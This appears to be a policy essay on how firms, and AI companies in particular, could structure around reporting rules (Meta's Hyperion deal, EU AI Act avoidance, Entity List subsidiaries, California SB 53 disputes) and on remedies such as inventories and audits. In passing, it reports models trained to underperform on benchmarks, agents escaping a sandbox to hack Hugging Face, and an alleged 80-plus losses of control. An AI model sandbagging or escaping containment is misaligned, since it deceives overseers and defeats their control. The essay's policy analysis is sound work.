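An expected-loss note would not have helped State Street under the 2009 rules, because the bank ran its conduits and could lose far more on them than the investors in the notes could. State Street warned in its 2008 report that the changes under discussion might force it to consolidate all four conduits in January 2010. Its structure had passed the old test but did not pass the new one, though one bank's experience does not show how the whole industry responded.

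Hyperion, an AI data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, shows how a company can still structure around the accounting tests. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the Hyperion venture and Meta would own 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Meta would be the developer of any model it trained there, whoever reported the building's debts, so the arrangement raises a question about debt but not about AI safety reports.

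Meta has a much larger part in the project than its 20% share. It is managing the construction and the property, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026), and a holding company for the venture has sold $27.3 billion of bonds to fund the project. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) adds that Meta will lease and operate the site.

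Meta also gave a *residual value guarantee*, a promise that the site will be worth at least a set amount if Meta leaves. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee made lenders compete for the deal, while the structure kept the debt off Meta's books. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that wants Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate, describes the terms in its *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*. Meta can end its lease every four years. If it did, the venture would sell the site, and Meta would cover any shortfall in what the bondholders and Blue Owl were owed. If they were owed $25 billion and the site sold for $18 billion, Meta would pay $7 billion, unless the contract capped its payment at a lower amount.

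Under FIN 46, that guarantee might well have given Meta most of the expected losses, and so put the debt on its balance sheet. Under the 2009 test, a large exposure to losses is not enough to require consolidation. IFR's *Hyperion irony designed for invisibility now on everyone's radar* quotes Meta's annual report for 2025, in which the company says it lacks the power to direct "the activities that most significantly impact the venture's economic performance". Meta therefore does not consolidate the venture.

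Who has power over the venture depends on which activities matter most to its success. If those are building and running the site, Meta's roles in both look a lot like power. If they come after Meta leaves, such as finding another tenant or choosing when to sell, the majority owner may have the stronger claim. Meta's right to leave could hurt the venture badly, but a tenant's right to leave does not by itself let it direct its landlord's business.

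Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged this decision as a *critical audit matter* because of the judgement it required, according to New Constructs' *Closing a New Accounting Loophole*. The label means that the decision was difficult and that a different conclusion might have been defensible, not that the auditor disagreed with it.

Companies can also design a deal to pass the power test, by giving a partner the decisions they expect to count most. They usually give up more this way than they did with a note. The sponsor of a conduit could pay a hedge fund a few million dollars a year and keep running everything, whereas a partner with real power may use it. If Blue Owl's funds can sell or re-let Hyperion against Meta's wishes, there is a good case for leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet and disclosing the guarantee. If other terms in the contracts prevent this, Meta has kept the power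 as well as the risk. Someone would have to read the contracts to know which is the case.

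## Whether AI companies could restructure to avoid reporting

Meta may have had to let its partners make some significant decisions about the Hyperion data center to keep the debt off its balance sheet. An AI company might have to give up less to leave a model out of its safety reports. It could move the model into a new company, describe the model's work as research, or stop training just below a compute threshold.

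### Three lawful ways round the EU Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this kind of conduct *avoision*, a blend of avoidance and evasion. It complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and leaves the company better off than ordinary compliance would. They sort possible responses to the EU AI Act into three tiers: leaving the Act's scope, entering one of its exemptions, or moving into a category with lighter duties.

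A company outside the EU could try to leave the Act's scope by putting a person between its model and its European customers. Suppose Wren 3 runs in Ohio, and an engineer there reads its advice before deciding how to change software that Larkfield sells in France. Larkfield could argue that its French customers receive the engineer's decision, not the model's output. The Act's drafters partly expected this, since Recital 22 gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering foreign companies. But the recital doesn't settle whether the engineer's decision counts as output.

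The exemption for scientific research matters most for the reporting boundary. Larkfield could label its engineers' work with Wren 3 as research, publish none of it, and later build the results into a product. Yew and colleagues think the Act does not clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. Pistillo thinks it mostly does, but a regulator would still have to find out what the work was for. The American state laws leave a similar opening. They do not count giving an outsider access mainly to evaluate a model as deployment, so Larkfield could call a customer's year of ordinary use a trial.

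A company could try to qualify for a category with lighter requirements by distilling a large model into one below the European compute threshold, or by spreading training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute. It could also test a model only on benchmarks that make it look weak, or train it to do badly on them. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to score differently depending on a password in the prompt. The experiment shows that training a model to underperform is feasible, but it is not evidence that a lab has done so to avoid reporting.

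| Tier | Hypothetical use by Larkfield | Observed case under another law |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scope | An engineer in Ohio passes on Wren 3's advice | Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not reach its remote servers |
| Enter an exemption | Staff call product work research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
| Choose a lighter category | Larkfield distils Wren 2 into a model below the threshold | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck |

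Yew and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, there was little documentation of companies avoiding the Act and no court had interpreted it. Avoidance also did not always work in the observed cases. A court refused to dismiss the claim against Google, and companies that described money-making work as "experimental" to escape American patent claims lost. The closest behaviour observed within AI is that training datasets meant only for research have sometimes ended up in commercial use.

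### New subsidiaries after an export ban

American export controls provide better evidence that AI companies restructure to avoid rules. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American technology, which the department usually refuses to grant. Kharon, which researches corporate ownership for businesses, describes two Chinese companies that formed subsidiaries after being put on the list.

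The department listed the chip designer Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries in October 2023. Biren then gained two more subsidiaries whose registered business includes chip design, and a year and a half later neither faced any American restrictions. The AI developer Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary barely five weeks after the department listed it, with about $63 million of capital and some of the same leaders. Kharon does not report that any of these three new subsidiaries bought restricted technology, and companies form subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, but Zhipu's timing suggests it may have been trying to avoid the restrictions.

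Companies can also get access to finished models through subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. That list restricts what the Defense Department buys, so the sales were lawful. Google said it allows such customers under terms that ban distillation, and OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. In June, OpenAI suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

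A company on the Entity List may lose its supply of advanced chips, so it has far more reason to restructure than a company that only has to file reports. These cases are therefore good evidence of how quickly an AI company can create a new entity, but much weaker evidence that a lab would do so to avoid reporting.

### The 50% rule and the 49% stake

The United States has written a rule to close this gap but has suspended it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the Affiliates Rule, which applies the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by listed companies. The bureau modelled it on a Treasury sanctions rule with the same threshold, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025). The suspension began that November and was due to last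 a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027.

In December 2026, an older test still applies. It covers listed companies and any parts of them that are not legally distinct, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A new subsidiary is legally distinct, so the test does not cover it.

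If the rule returns, it will count direct, indirect and combined ownership. Three invented firms show how much depends on the percentage:

- A listed company owns 49% of the first firm and an unlisted investor owns 51%. The rule does not apply.
- Two listed companies own 30% and 20% of the second. Together they own 50%, so the rule applies.
- A listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the third firm. The rule applies to both, although the listed company's share of the firm's profits is only 50% × 50% = 25%.

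A parent that owns half of a firm can free it from the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent, which changes almost nothing about who runs the firm. The parent may still supply the staff, choose the managers under a contract, or rely on a friendly owner of the other shares.

A newer rule on data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does not use an ownership percentage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from circumventing export controls by renting computers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate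 parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese group therefore gains nothing by adding another subsidiary in Singapore, but a joint venture with no obvious parent would be harder to classify.

### A spin-off under the state laws

The state AI laws define affiliates by control, not by percentage of ownership, so cutting a stake from 50% to 49% doesn't by itself end affiliate status. Suppose Larkfield moves its next training run, for a model called Wren 4, into Finch, a new company with no revenue. Larkfield keeps 49% of Finch, and outside investors hold the rest and choose its directors.

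If Larkfield really has given up control, Finch is not a large frontier developer, so it is exempt from the safety framework, the internal-use summaries and the main penalties. Larkfield's own summaries would not have to cover Wren 4 either, because another company developed it.

The split has drawbacks for Larkfield, though. Larkfield is now a third party, so Finch must publish a short transparency report by the day Larkfield's engineers receive Wren 4 for ordinary work. The report would make Wren 4's existence public, which the law never required for Wren 3. Larkfield could try to prevent that by calling its engineers' work an evaluation. Larkfield would also depend on another company's directors for its best model. If it kept a contractual right to direct Finch, the two would be affiliates, and Larkfield's revenue would make Finch a large developer.

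Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger could cover Finch without anyone having to decide who controls it, if Finch spends enough. The FRONTIER Act's version might not cover Finch, because it also requires revenue above $50 million.

### Disputes over California's law

The public disputes over SB 53 so far have been about how OpenAI handled models it had acknowledged, not a hidden model or a new company. The first came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear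 to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. It also explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

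A second accusation followed in September. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI was to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

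California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, though that exclusion probably does not cover a test of hacking skill. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

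In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Bonta sued both the operating company and the foundation above it, so the group's structure did not keep either out of the case. No court has ruled on these claims. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* but printed no reply.

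The Midas Project could make its accusations because OpenAI had published both the promises and the system cards. Outsiders had no comparable documents for the 80 losses of control.

### Which remedies would reveal a missing system

Most proposed remedies make it harder to justify leaving a system out. A remedy can instead make it easier for somebody to discover that the system exists.

| Remedy | Would it reveal a system the company had left out? |
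|---|---|
| Fixed line | No, unless outsiders can observe what it measures |
| Broad standard | No, but it helps once an investigation has begun |
| Anti-avoidance clause | No, unless companies must disclose their arrangements |
| Inventory with reasons for exclusions | Yes, if the company lists it honestly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if an employee knows and comes forward |
| Illinois audit | Possibly, but the auditor does not have to look for it |

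Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, but they give companies a reason to stay just below them. Broad standards are harder to avoid in this way. Bonta, for example, could use unfair-competition law even though the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. But the breach had come to light through Hugging Face, not through that law. Yew and colleagues suggest a middle course for Europe, in which technical standards would specify how to count compute in decentralised training and lawmakers would confirm that using human go-betweens does not exempt a system from the Act.

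An *anti-avoidance clause*, a device from tax law, lets an authority ignore an arrangement made mainly to escape a rule. An AI version could require a developer to report on any system it had moved elsewhere mainly to avoid reporting it. The agency would have to prove that motive, which would be hard in the case of a company like Larkfield Bio, which may exist for tax or investment reasons. The 2009 accounting rules offer a version that is easier to apply, since companies must disregard terms that have no substantive effect, whatever the reason for including them.

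An inventory would do more, because each large developer would give the agency a confidential list of every model above a low compute limit and every version its staff use for work, with a reason for each one it left out of its reports. Larkfield might write that it excluded Wren Lite because training took 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting synthetic data. The agency would then know that the model exists and that its exclusion depends on a disputed way of counting. The inventory would not reveal a model that Larkfield left off, but the omission would be a false statement, which the legislature could punish, rather than a lawful judgement about scope.

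Employees are the most likely source of information about a deliberate omission. Several hundred people use Wren 3, so Larkfield could hardly keep it secret from its staff. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. California's protection covers reports of catastrophic risk as well as violations, which matters because an employee who sees a lawful exclusion has no violation to report. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who used it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, they will also have to summarize these reports for officers and directors every quarter. The firm adds that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

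Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, identifies material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor's powers are substantial, but the developer writes the framework. An auditor could review everything Larkfield supplied about Wren 2 and never learn of another model. The record-keeping rule also fits internal models poorly, because the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is "deployed" plus five years, and Larkfield never deploys Wren 3.

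An auditor could search for missing models by comparing the inventory with the company's computers. Suppose Larkfield has 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that its listed models account for 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a 90-day quarter:

- seconds in the quarter: 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 million
- total computation: 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million = 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- unexplained: 6.2 × 10²⁵ − 5.0 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

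The unexplained computing capacity is enough to train a model above the European threshold. It might also consist of idle chips and failed runs, so the auditor would have to ask Larkfield how it was used. The check would miss a model that Larkfield trained on rented computers unless the auditor also saw the rental bills.

### Whether evasion is likely enough to matter

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith splits to be easy to spot because so few American companies are at the frontier. Outsiders also watch these companies closely. The Midas Project, for example, raised its February complaint within about a week of the model's release. If Larkfield's researchers all moved to a company called Finch, journalists and rivals would probably notice within days.

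The savings are small as well. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for making some AI systems comply with the EU Act, which is well under 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. A frontier developer would be unlikely to split in two to save that much. It might do so to keep an unreleased model secret from competitors, but confidential filings already protect most of that information.

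Broad rules also burden companies that are not trying to avoid them. Under the suspended Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the owner's stake must get a licence, even if the stake turns out to be 2%, according to JD Supra. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to a frontier AI bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. If Larkfield builds a smaller model to stay below a threshold, that model may be safer, but an anti-avoidance clause could still treat it as avoidance.

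These are good arguments against sweeping clauses and against treating every subsidiary as suspect. They are weaker against an inventory, because outside scrutiny works best on releases and reorganisations, and a journalist could not see a company relabel an internal model as research. An inventory limited to large frontier developers would take Larkfield a few days' work each quarter and require nothing of a start-up.
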